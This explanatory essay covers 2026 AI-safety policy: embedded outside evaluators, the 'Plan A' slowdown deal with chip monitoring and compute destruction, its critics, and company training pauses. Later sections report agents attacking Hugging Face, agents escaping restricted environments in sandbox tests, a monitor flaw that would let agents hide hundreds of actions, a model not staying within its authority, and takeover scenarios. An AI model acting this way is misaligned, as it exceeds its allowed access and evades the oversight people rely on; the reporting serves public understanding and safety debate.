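Embedded evaluators could narrow that gap because they watch events as they happen. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company, in an essay that also called for slower AI progress. Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they could follow a model through training, see how managers decide to use it, and talk to staff. They could also check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

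AI companies had already let outsiders examine unreleased systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and published its original review and an update. But an evaluator who visits for a month or reads a finished report can miss what happens between evaluations, which matters most if progress is fast.

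In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish some of the relevant information because rivals or criminals could use it. Evaluators can read this information and tell the public what they conclude. The public has to trust the evaluators, so their independence matters a great deal.

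Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, though it says pooled or government money should eventually replace this arrangement. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI may struggle to meet the first condition. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as former White House adviser David Sacks question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

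OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI systems: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access" to material such as source code, training data and unfinished models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

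The terms on publication matter just as much. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that matter most in the scenario's sequence. This part of the arrangement may therefore help OpenAI correct its mistakes without telling the public or the government about them. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and some limits may loosen. But both companies' programmes rest on voluntary promises, and a company could narrow them if it fell behind in a race, which is when they would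 matter most.

### Disclosure without a slowdown

The founders' case for speed is an argument against delay, but not necessarily against disclosure. Letting an evaluator read training records or publishing a company's automation figures need not slow research much. Some other safeguards, such as keeping research teams apart, do slow it, and someone who wants full automation soon could reasonably oppose them while accepting outside evaluators.

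Besiroglu has himself asked for more openness on one point. He told Patel that some AI companies give their research teams different amounts of computing power and staff, which could help show how far one can replace the other. As far as he knew, no company had published the results, and he said he would "love to see" them. That falls well short of supporting a legal duty to disclose them. But such data bear directly on whether AI research can advance faster than the wider economy, and outsiders can't get them without the companies' help.

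A supporter of rapid automation might still worry about disclosure, because if evaluators reported that a company's AI had begun to improve itself quickly, governments would come under pressure to stop it. The founders expect no such report soon, so by their own forecast the rule should do them little harm. Such a report would be evidence for the scenario's sequence, and the debate would then shift from whether to inspect the companies to whether to slow them down.

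## What slowdown do the scenario authors propose, and could it work?

*AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", but its authors did not recommend the slowdown. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander treats both endings as disasters. The slowdown avoids an AI takeover but leaves a few people ruling everyone else. The team does recommend Plan A, which it designed to avoid both outcomes.

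In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that the authors recommend a few main policies in Plan A and that most of the rest is their guess at what would follow. For example, foreigners in the story receive a smaller share of AI's wealth than Americans do. The authors would like equal shares in the long run but doubt that an American government would agree.

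### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, AI alarms Washington several times in the late 2020s, and the president concludes that the government has lost control of the technology. Advisers warn that if America slowed down alone, China would overtake it, so the president proposes that both countries slow down together. The authors assume that America chooses wisely but that all other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. They still expect China to accept. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's leaders would share many American fears about AI, and because China is losing the race, it would benefit from an enforced tie.

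Under the deal, each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator above them. Each also watches the other's companies and complains, bargains or threatens if it sees something dangerous. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that this would resemble the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War more than a treaty that two leaders sign before going home. Hundreds of officials on each side would talk constantly, without trusting each other.

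The two governments first declare where their AI chips are. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design these chips, and only a few factories can make them. Most of the chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records can help inspectors find the rest. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. After that, factories send new chips only to licensed data centres, which the other country may inspect.

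All new training then stops for about six months in 2029. Existing data centres keep serving customers, but engineers refit them so that they can't run large training jobs. Meanwhile, companies build new data centres with monitoring equipment. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could do this in six to eighteen months. He says governments could start today by switching the chips off and sending inspectors to check by hand that they are cold, though customers would lose the service in the meantime. The first batch of monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and after that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

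Training resumes under *total research transparency*. Companies publish their algorithms, their training methods and a running log of what their research data centres are doing. Customers' conversations stay private. Companies also keep secret their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Publishing the research lets outside scientists look for dangers and lets rival companies expose one another. Kokotajlo doesn't trust ordinary auditors to do this, because a company could misbehave between their visits or pass off dangerous work as harmless safety research.

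The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the plan's "beating heart". But some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought more normal auditing would probably be enough, and Larsen has written that the plan could still work with weaker transparency. Kokotajlo suspects that full transparency is the part least likely to happen. Even with full transparency, the public would see nearly all the code but only some of the training data, and AI auditors would have to examine the rest.

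Regulators in the two countries set a ceiling on AI's capabilities and raise it together. They steer companies towards improving AI with more computing power instead of new algorithms, because governments can destroy chips but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. Since the leading companies publish their research and can't race ahead, others catch up. By 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Countries that join the deal receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

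The governments also limit how many chips and robots the world produces, and companies trade permits for them. Without such limits, economic growth could become an arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and a Chinese economy of the same size grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. The most advanced industry operates only in special economic zones that all the parties monitor, which should make it harder for anyone to develop weapons in secret.

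The permits help pay for a *citizen's dividend*, an income for people who have lost their jobs to AI. It starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a collapse in the price of most goods. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would total roughly $540 trillion a year, more than fifteen times what the American economy produces today. A dividend of that size is only possible if the authors' growth forecast is roughly right.

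In the mid-2030s AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and the governments halt progress there. Kokotajlo puts this second pause in the late 2030s. The authors think people could still control such systems by running them in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take years, and by having AI systems from rival companies watch them. The systems spend this period working out how to make their successors safe. Around 2040, once people have good reason to trust the AIs, they give the AIs final control over nuclear weapons and a few other vital powers. Superintelligence follows that year, instead of in 2030. Alexander says that events follow each other so quickly partly for the sake of the story, and that the world should wait until 2100 if safety took that long.

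### Why the authors don't propose a complete halt

The authors call a complete halt to more capable AI "Plan S". They take it seriously but think it could collapse within a decade or so. The START nuclear arms treaties lasted about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two. If a halt will end anyway, they would rather use the time to develop AI carefully than begin a new race no better prepared.

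Hidden chips are another reason not to wait too long. The authors calculate that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If everyone else had made no progress in that time, it could then overtake them all. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so laboratories might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide almost anywhere.

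The best length for a slowdown therefore depends partly on how long countries can keep to a deal. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that such deals could last for decades. If a ten-year slowdown required America simply to trust China, he would want something faster than Plan A.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

A temporary slowdown carries its own risk because the world keeps building data centres while the deal lasts. If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more computing power. In Kokotajlo's example, companies that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, even without counting what they had learned in the meantime.

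To prevent this, the authors propose *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States and China would each be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Each would keep about as much computing power as it had before the deal, stored where the other couldn't reach it. If the deal failed, they would use the threat of destruction to return the world to roughly the hardware it had at the start, which is what the authors mean by making the deal reversible.

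They suggest using two methods together. Chip designers could make each new chip stop working unless it regularly receives a code from the rival country. Countries could also build their new data centres where the rival could easily seize them. America's would go in Mongolia and China's in Canada, or in other willing countries. If the deal collapsed, American forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and the Chinese staff would presumably wreck the chips before those forces arrived. Neither country would have to fire missiles at the other's home territory, which could start a world war.

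The authors want any country that destroys its rival's chips to expect to lose its own. It should therefore attack only to stop something it fears more, such as an intelligence explosion that would leave it powerless. The two governments would settle lesser disputes, such as those over tariffs, through ordinary diplomacy.

The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the scheme a version of MAIM, or "mutual assured AI malfunction", an earlier proposal for countries to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their security. Plan A makes sabotage easier by having each side agree in advance to stay vulnerable to it. But even if the chips were destroyed, both sides would still have every algorithm published during the deal.

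### The authors' own odds

The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Combining these estimates gives a 4–17% chance of a deal that also avoids catastrophe.

Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve an AI system they wrongly believe to be safe, probably in the deal's early years, when they have the least experience. His next biggest worry is that the deal will break down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

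The team has played about ten Plan A scenarios in tabletop exercises, and on average they went much better than scenarios in which countries raced. But in roughly two, the players limited computing power without looking at how companies used it, and made little progress on safety. After a few years a new American government lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers made AI safe, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. The games show some specific ways Plan A could fail, but they are weak evidence that it would work, because its authors ran them and assumed from the start that both governments wanted a deal.

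Timing may be an even bigger problem. The deal in the story begins in 2029, but in the July interview Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and he has since moved it earlier. The event that negotiators most need to control could therefore happen before the deal begins.

By July, Kokotajlo had decided that the story should have started with American regulation. He suggested, as one option, making companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guessed they now use about half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25–50%. China might catch up a little, but he thinks it copies so much from American companies that slowing them would slow China too. America could do this without waiting for a treaty, and China might take later American proposals more seriously if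 America had already made some sacrifices. The scenario authors expect the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly, and those companies would have obvious reasons to fight this rule too.

### Would a broken deal be worse than no deal?

Tom Davidson, of the AI research group Forethought, supports slowing AI down but fears that Plan A could make a later race more dangerous. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the new data centres to dry wood that a city piles up while a fire burns outside its gates.

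His calculation uses the scenario authors' own figures. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The authors estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that began in 2033 would run 25 times (5 × 5) faster than one that began in 2030, and one that began in 2040 would run about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

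Knowledge would also build up during the deal, because companies could study new algorithms even though regulators would forbid them to use the dangerous ones. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. More companies and countries would be able to try this, since one of Plan A's aims is to spread capability widely.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. If the risk of extinction is already 99%, a faster race can add at most one percentage point. If it is 10%, perhaps because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed. Suppose the risk is 5% if the deal lasts and 60% if it collapses, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. The overall risk with a deal is then about 33%, which is far below 99% but more than three times 10%. People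 who agree about everything else in Plan A could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to sign the deal.

The authors propose destroying the chips, but Davidson doubts that countries would manage this in time. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, inspectors who need several days to spot it may be too late. The cheating country could use millions of expert AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. It could also copy its best models to somewhere safe, disable the shutdown codes, or fly in troops to defend its data centres.

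In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, the blogger 1a3orn argues that no signal shows that an AI project has become too dangerous as clearly as radar shows a nuclear missile launch. Each country also knows that the other can see a launch. To judge an AI project, governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree.

Even with clear evidence of cheating, a government might not punish it for fear of retaliation. In nuclear deterrence, that fear discourages the country that would strike first, but here it discourages the victim. If America broke the deal, China could destroy America's data centres, but it would lose its own in return. To stop America from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy America's new chip factories and robots, and America could do the same to China's. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of both economies.

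Destroying the chips would also put China further behind. In Plan A, America has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. In the stored hardware that would survive, their shares are 80% and 8%. China would go from having more than half as much computing power as America to having a tenth as much.

Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and says they should be. If other countries let America go ahead, he argues, it would probably be because several years of open research had persuaded them that the danger was small. Even if they were wrong, he says, the world would be better prepared than it is now. This is a fair reply if governments hesitate because AI looks safe, but a weaker one if they hesitate because they don't want to wreck their own economies, which is the case that worries Davidson most.

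Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. That would remove the hesitation, but people would have to trust AI with a military decision in order to protect themselves from AI.

He leans towards stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories instead, and letting algorithms improve slowly. If a deal to do this collapsed, countries would need time to build more hardware before they could race at full speed. They could also change their minds later, since adding data centres is much easier than persuading people to destroy them.

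Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but sees drawbacks. Better algorithms leak to secret projects, and safety methods that worked on one kind of AI could fail on a new kind. Extra computing power, by contrast, would let companies use safer designs that need more of it. They could choose a model that reasons in readable English even if it needed ten times as much computing power as one whose reasoning nobody could follow.

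According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen thinks the plan's building programme makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat, monitoring is reliable, and countries can count on the chips being destroyed. Davidson disputes the last two. He also worries that the plan would help China catch up, so that China might win a race if the plan collapsed. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.

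### Cheating and cheap discoveries

The authors expected people to worry about cheating, so they worked through an example in which China hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. They estimated how much power the project would need, how it would get its chips and how fast it could progress. They argue that if the open projects have 98.5% of the chips, about 66 times as many as all hidden projects combined, governments can let them advance fast enough to stay ahead.

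Some critics think a small secret project might reach superintelligence within a couple of years even under a deal to slow AI. Kokotajlo replies that if so little hardware were enough, today's giant data centres could do it in months, so the world would be in even more danger without a deal. But if an intelligence explosion needs a lot of hardware, a deal becomes much easier to enforce. His reply shows that a slowdown would be more urgent if few chips were enough, but not that it would be more feasible.

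Someone might also discover an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that Plan A increases this risk because it requires companies to publish their research. He wanted governments to restrict the publication and teaching of advanced AI research, as they do for nuclear weapons research.

Another reader replied that secrecy wouldn't solve the problem if American and Chinese officials were watching each other's laboratories, because both governments would learn of the discovery and each could secretly use it. One of the plan's authors said he was open to tighter restrictions if they became politically possible, but thought they would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Plan A slows the search for new algorithms, but limits on large data centres would no longer be enough if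 someone found an algorithm that needed hardly any hardware.

### Could enforcement lead to tyranny?

Before he co-founded Mechanize, Barnett wrote an essay on the possibility of an indefinite AI pause. He and other opponents of a pause warned that a government strong enough to enforce one worldwide might become a permanent tyranny. As chips got cheaper, more people could break the rules, so the authorities would have to watch more people. If those authorities then abused their power, there might be nobody outside their reach left to resist, and humanity could lose its future without going extinct.

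Many readers similarly objected to Plan A, calling it a surveillance state. Alexander replies that its rules apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. American regulators already treat makers and sellers of addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. He estimates that the chip industry, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, would become more heavily regulated than 95% of American industries.

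Ordinary people could keep their phones and laptops. A single advanced AI chip costs about $40,000, and the authors estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could assemble that many in secret. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to limit it or require chips that can't train AI.

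Alexander admits that banning new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would cost people some freedom. The authors hope that publishing algorithms will make up for this, because companies in several countries could then build similar models. But Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban and ignore the publication requirement. The public would then lose its freely available models without being able to see what the companies were doing. This is a serious weakness because governments rarely adopt a whole plan.

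Kokotajlo argues that Plan A makes dictatorship less likely. Without it, a company six months ahead could gain an overwhelming lead during an intelligence explosion, and whoever controlled the company could dominate everyone else. Under the plan, several companies would have similar systems, and outsiders could check whether anyone was training AI to serve the private aims of a president or chief executive.

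Séb Krier, a policy specialist at an AI company who used to work for the British government, thinks the scenario authors worry too much about companies and too little about states. He points out that states have committed most of history's worst abuses, and that officials could misuse the power to monitor data centres or shut down most AI training. The scenario authors reply in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the American government can already inspect data centres, commandeer companies and block the release of models, and that Plan A would let everyone else see what the government sees. One reader objected that using those powers now loses a president political support and might fail in court. A permanent system for monitoring and stopping AI research could make them much easier to use.

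Barnett's warning applies most strongly to a pause with no end, and the authors partly share his concern. Alexander writes that keeping dangerous AI out of reach for many decades could require measures that look authoritarian, which he gives as a reason to use the time well instead of stopping for fifty years. But Plan A lets the second pause continue for as long as AI remains unsafe. If researchers still hadn't made AI safe by 2060, governments would have to choose between the dangers of superintelligence and those of ever stricter enforcement.

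### Planning or trial and error?

More broadly, Krier objects that Plan A tries to settle too much in advance. He thinks societies learn by using a technology and correcting mistakes as they appear. If the world had paused AI at GPT-2, a language model from 2019, people would know far less about AI safety today. The authors answer that they would pause only after AI had become about as capable as people could control, and that their plan would give the world ten more years for trial and error. Without it, companies might have only a few months to experiment before handing their work over to AI.

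Both sides therefore claim to protect trial and error. Krier's approach looks much worse if companies can automate their own research first, or if a misaligned system can hide its aims until nobody can stop it.

Krier also doesn't expect growth of 50% in 2032, because people need time to make robots reliable, change the law and reorganise firms. He adds that companies forced to publish their discoveries will have less reason to make them. The authors accept this last point and welcome the effect, since they want fewer new algorithms. They say he hasn't answered their detailed arguments about growth.

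He also finds the politics naive. He asks what would happen to Taiwan, and whether the Chinese state would let the public watch its regulators. In their response, the authors repeat that China should want a deal because it is losing the race, but they don't answer either question. They concede that their proposed tax on AI persuasion needs more work.

The exchange was bad-tempered. The authors accused Krier of seriously misrepresenting them, and he had in places, for example by suggesting they wanted a central planner for the whole world. But several readers thought the authors had also labelled ordinary disagreements as misrepresentations. One author then conceded that Plan A does involve governments more in AI, which is a real drawback if they are likely to use that power badly. He thought the main disagreement was whether superintelligence is possible, and that Krier doubted it. The reader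 he was answering said they firmly expected superintelligence and were still sceptical of the plan.

Mechanize's founders don't appear to have published a response to Plan A. Erdil agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a serious plan, but that doesn't mean he endorses Plan A. The founders can't reject it on Krier's economic grounds, because they too expect the economy to double every year or two. They could more easily accept Krier's case for learning by trial and error, which fits their forecast that AI will spread through one job after another. They could also use Barnett's warning about tyranny, although he made it before Plan A existed and was discussing a longer and more centralised pause.

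## If full automation is inevitable, is there any point in delaying it?

Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, think nobody can prevent full automation. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. If they are right, Plan A's ten-year delay might seem like wasted effort.

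Their argument has four premises:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies can appear only in roughly one order. Nobody could have built a telescope before people learned to grind lenses.
2. Inventors who have never heard of each other, and societies with no contact, arrive at the same technologies. It therefore matters little who does the inventing or what they value.
3. When a technology offers large, rapid advantages that nothing else can match, attempts to prevent it fail.
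4. AI that replaces workers has such an advantage over AI that only assists them, because it never has to wait for a person.

The founders conclude that full automation will come eventually, whatever people decide now. They separately claim that it is desirable, which is why they want it sooner.

### Do the founders' examples support them?

Their examples include several nearly simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. If Bell had never lived, people would probably have had the telephone at about the same time.

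These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but weaker evidence about what governments can do, because no government was trying to stop anyone from smelting aluminium. A list of successful inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented but didn't.

The founders' own AI example leaves some room for delay. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They consider this quick, but two years is a long time for someone who fears an intelligence explosion, and that gap occurred without anyone trying to slow things down.

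The founders also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. The Maya built a road more than sixty miles long but had no wheeled vehicles to use on it. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draft animals, but Drago notes that people could have pushed the carts.

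The missing carts are evidence against the idea that every society makes the same inventions in the same order, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about technologies with large advantages. Drago accepts that lacking the wheel held societies back, and the Spanish did conquer the Aztecs. Isolated societies could also go without a useful invention for centuries, whereas today's AI companies watch each other closely.

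The founders treat nuclear power as an easy technology to restrict, since people who give it up can burn coal or gas instead. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. But more than eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them, though many others could have built them. That record offers more hope for slowing a technology than for abolishing it. AI is harder to restrain in one respect because, unlike warheads, it makes the countries that use it richer.

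Encryption is the founders' best example of failed control. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted backdoors that would let the government read encrypted messages, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Anyone could copy that software for almost nothing, whereas training a leading AI model takes an enormous data centre. Once the model is trained, though, a thief can copy its weights much as people copied encryption software. Governments therefore have far more control before training than after a model has leaked.

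Human cloning looks like an exception to the founders' rule, because it has been feasible for about a generation and the world has held back. The founders reply that cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a serious competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. This is a reasonable reply if the question is whether people can give up a technology forever, but a generation would be more than enough for someone who wants a ten-year delay. Even so, cloning is a poor precedent for AI, because nobody was losing much by waiting.

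Drago complains that no example could count against the founders' argument. They can say that any technology developed early offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology not developed either lacked one or hasn't had enough time. He is only partly right, because anyone can ask in advance how large and how rapid a technology's advantages would be, and AI's look both large and rapid. But a forecast that something will happen "eventually" can never be proved wrong, and it gives no reason to prefer 2035 to 2060.

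### Why inevitability doesn't settle the timing

The founders doubt that people can entirely forgo a powerful technology, but they write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible." The scenario authors hold much the same view of superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look*, they think people can't prevent it but can slow it down until the world is ready.

Full automation could be worth delaying even if it is inevitable. People go to great lengths to postpone death, which is also inevitable. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how good or bad the outcome would be and whether people could use the extra time to improve it. Both groups expect the technology to arrive eventually, so its inevitability can't explain their disagreement. The founders' argument counts against a permanent ban, but the scenario authors aren't asking for one.

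The case for speed therefore rests on the claim that full automation is desirable. The founders expect abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, so a delay would mean some people die before the cures arrive. They spend only a few paragraphs on this claim, after a long discussion of inevitability. The only reason for delay they consider is to keep human labour relevant. They don't discuss misaligned AI or the concentration of power, which are the scenario authors' main reasons for delay.

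Barnett himself had described one large downside earlier in 2025. In an article that Drago quotes, he guessed that there was a one in three chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. The founders expect people to live on investments, government payments or charity instead, and point out that rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. Drago replies that many oil states neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue. Barnett has also conceded that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. If people's welfare will depend on how well governments share the wealth, then time to prepare has some value, even for someone who shares the founders' enthusiasm.

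### Can people choose what kind of AI to build?

Drago thinks people can influence the order in which technologies arrive and the form they take. *Differential technological development* means speeding up safer or protective technologies so they are ready before dangerous ones. A country could, for example, fund better defences against hacking before anyone builds better hacking tools.

One of his examples is renewable energy, which governments subsidised long before it could compete on price. Costs fell as production grew, and it now competes with fossil fuels. He also cites the Apollo programme, which put people on the moon when no ordinary market would have paid for it. He includes the AI industry too, since Google gave away its research on the transformer and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. He thinks these choices brought advanced AI decades closer, though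 he doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. If choices can speed up a technology that much, other choices might have slowed it down.

Renewable energy spread widely because it became cheap. For assistive AI to do the same, it would have to compete with AI that replaces workers, and the founders doubt that it can. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

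Drago answers that the individuals who want tools to help them keep their jobs far outnumber the companies that want systems to replace whole jobs. With more customers, the makers of assistive tools could improve them faster. He suggests personal AI systems that learn one user's knowledge and act only for that user, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and powerful but narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He has a stake in this too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing such personal systems.

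Part of Drago's case is now weaker. In 2025 he could say that assistive tools were already useful while AI agents mostly struggled, but by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. The founders' premise looks stronger over the long run, because if a machine can do the whole job, waiting for a person only slows it down. But Drago's argument doesn't require assistive AI to stay competitive forever. He points out that people can buy such tools only while they have money to spend. If the tools came first, ordinary people might own more of the AI economy by the time full automation arrived, and a delay would make that order more likely.

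### Would others build it anyway?

The founders say the only real choice is between hastening full automation and waiting for others to begin it. Anthropic has used a similar argument to explain why it builds a technology it considers dangerous. Lawfare quotes the company as saying that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier. Some safety researchers stay in their jobs for the same reason. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic in September, wrote that many feel trapped because less conscientious people would replace them, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

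Defending Mechanize on the grounds that full automation is inevitable reduces the benefits of its work by as much as the harms. Suppose the company brings full automation forward by a week. People get new cures a week earlier but have a week less to prepare. If rivals would have done most of the same work, the company might bring automation forward by only a day, which would reduce both effects. The founders can't claim that hurrying saves lives and also that it does no harm because it changes nothing.

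Anthropic's version partly avoids this problem, because the company claims to make AI safer, not just to make it arrive earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a successful company can push others to copy its safety practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

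If one leading American company closed, full automation might not arrive much later, because a rival would probably reach the same point within months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year.

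The companies behind the leading AI developers stay close partly by copying them. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. They can train their models on American models' answers, adopt methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. Some companies may therefore be able to achieve full automation soon only because another company does it first.

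This also means that an American slowdown would slow China somewhat. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies only held back finished models, the lead might not shrink, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. These are rough estimates, but even a 14-month lead couldn't cover a ten-year slowdown, so Plan A would still need China's agreement.

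Drago thinks individuals matter more than the argument implies, because very few people can advance the most capable AI. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, and raised the offer by half when he refused. The price Google reportedly discussed for Mechanize also supports Drago's view. But these prices reflect what a team is worth to one company competing with others. A team could put its employer well ahead of rivals while barely changing when the industry reaches full automation.

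The argument is also much weaker when applied to the whole industry. Each company may be right that its rivals would carry on without it, but it is also one of the rivals the others are worried about. If they all slowed down together, far fewer people would be left to build the technology anyway.

### How much did companies delay in 2026?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The statement asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk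 losing ground to less cautious rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some training on their own, several times and briefly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks and applied to training that prepares models for release, and that its largest planned training run waited until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

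OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown ways out, which OpenAI says it has fixed.

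Even this short pause produced useful safety work, but that work probably missed some problems. In a separate review, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but that METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

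Also in September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. Shelving a release keeps a model from the public, but doesn't by itself stop the company from using it for research.

Anthropic's longest training delay came in November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, until at least January. Amodei, the CEO, says that no incident prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security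 work and may extend the delay.

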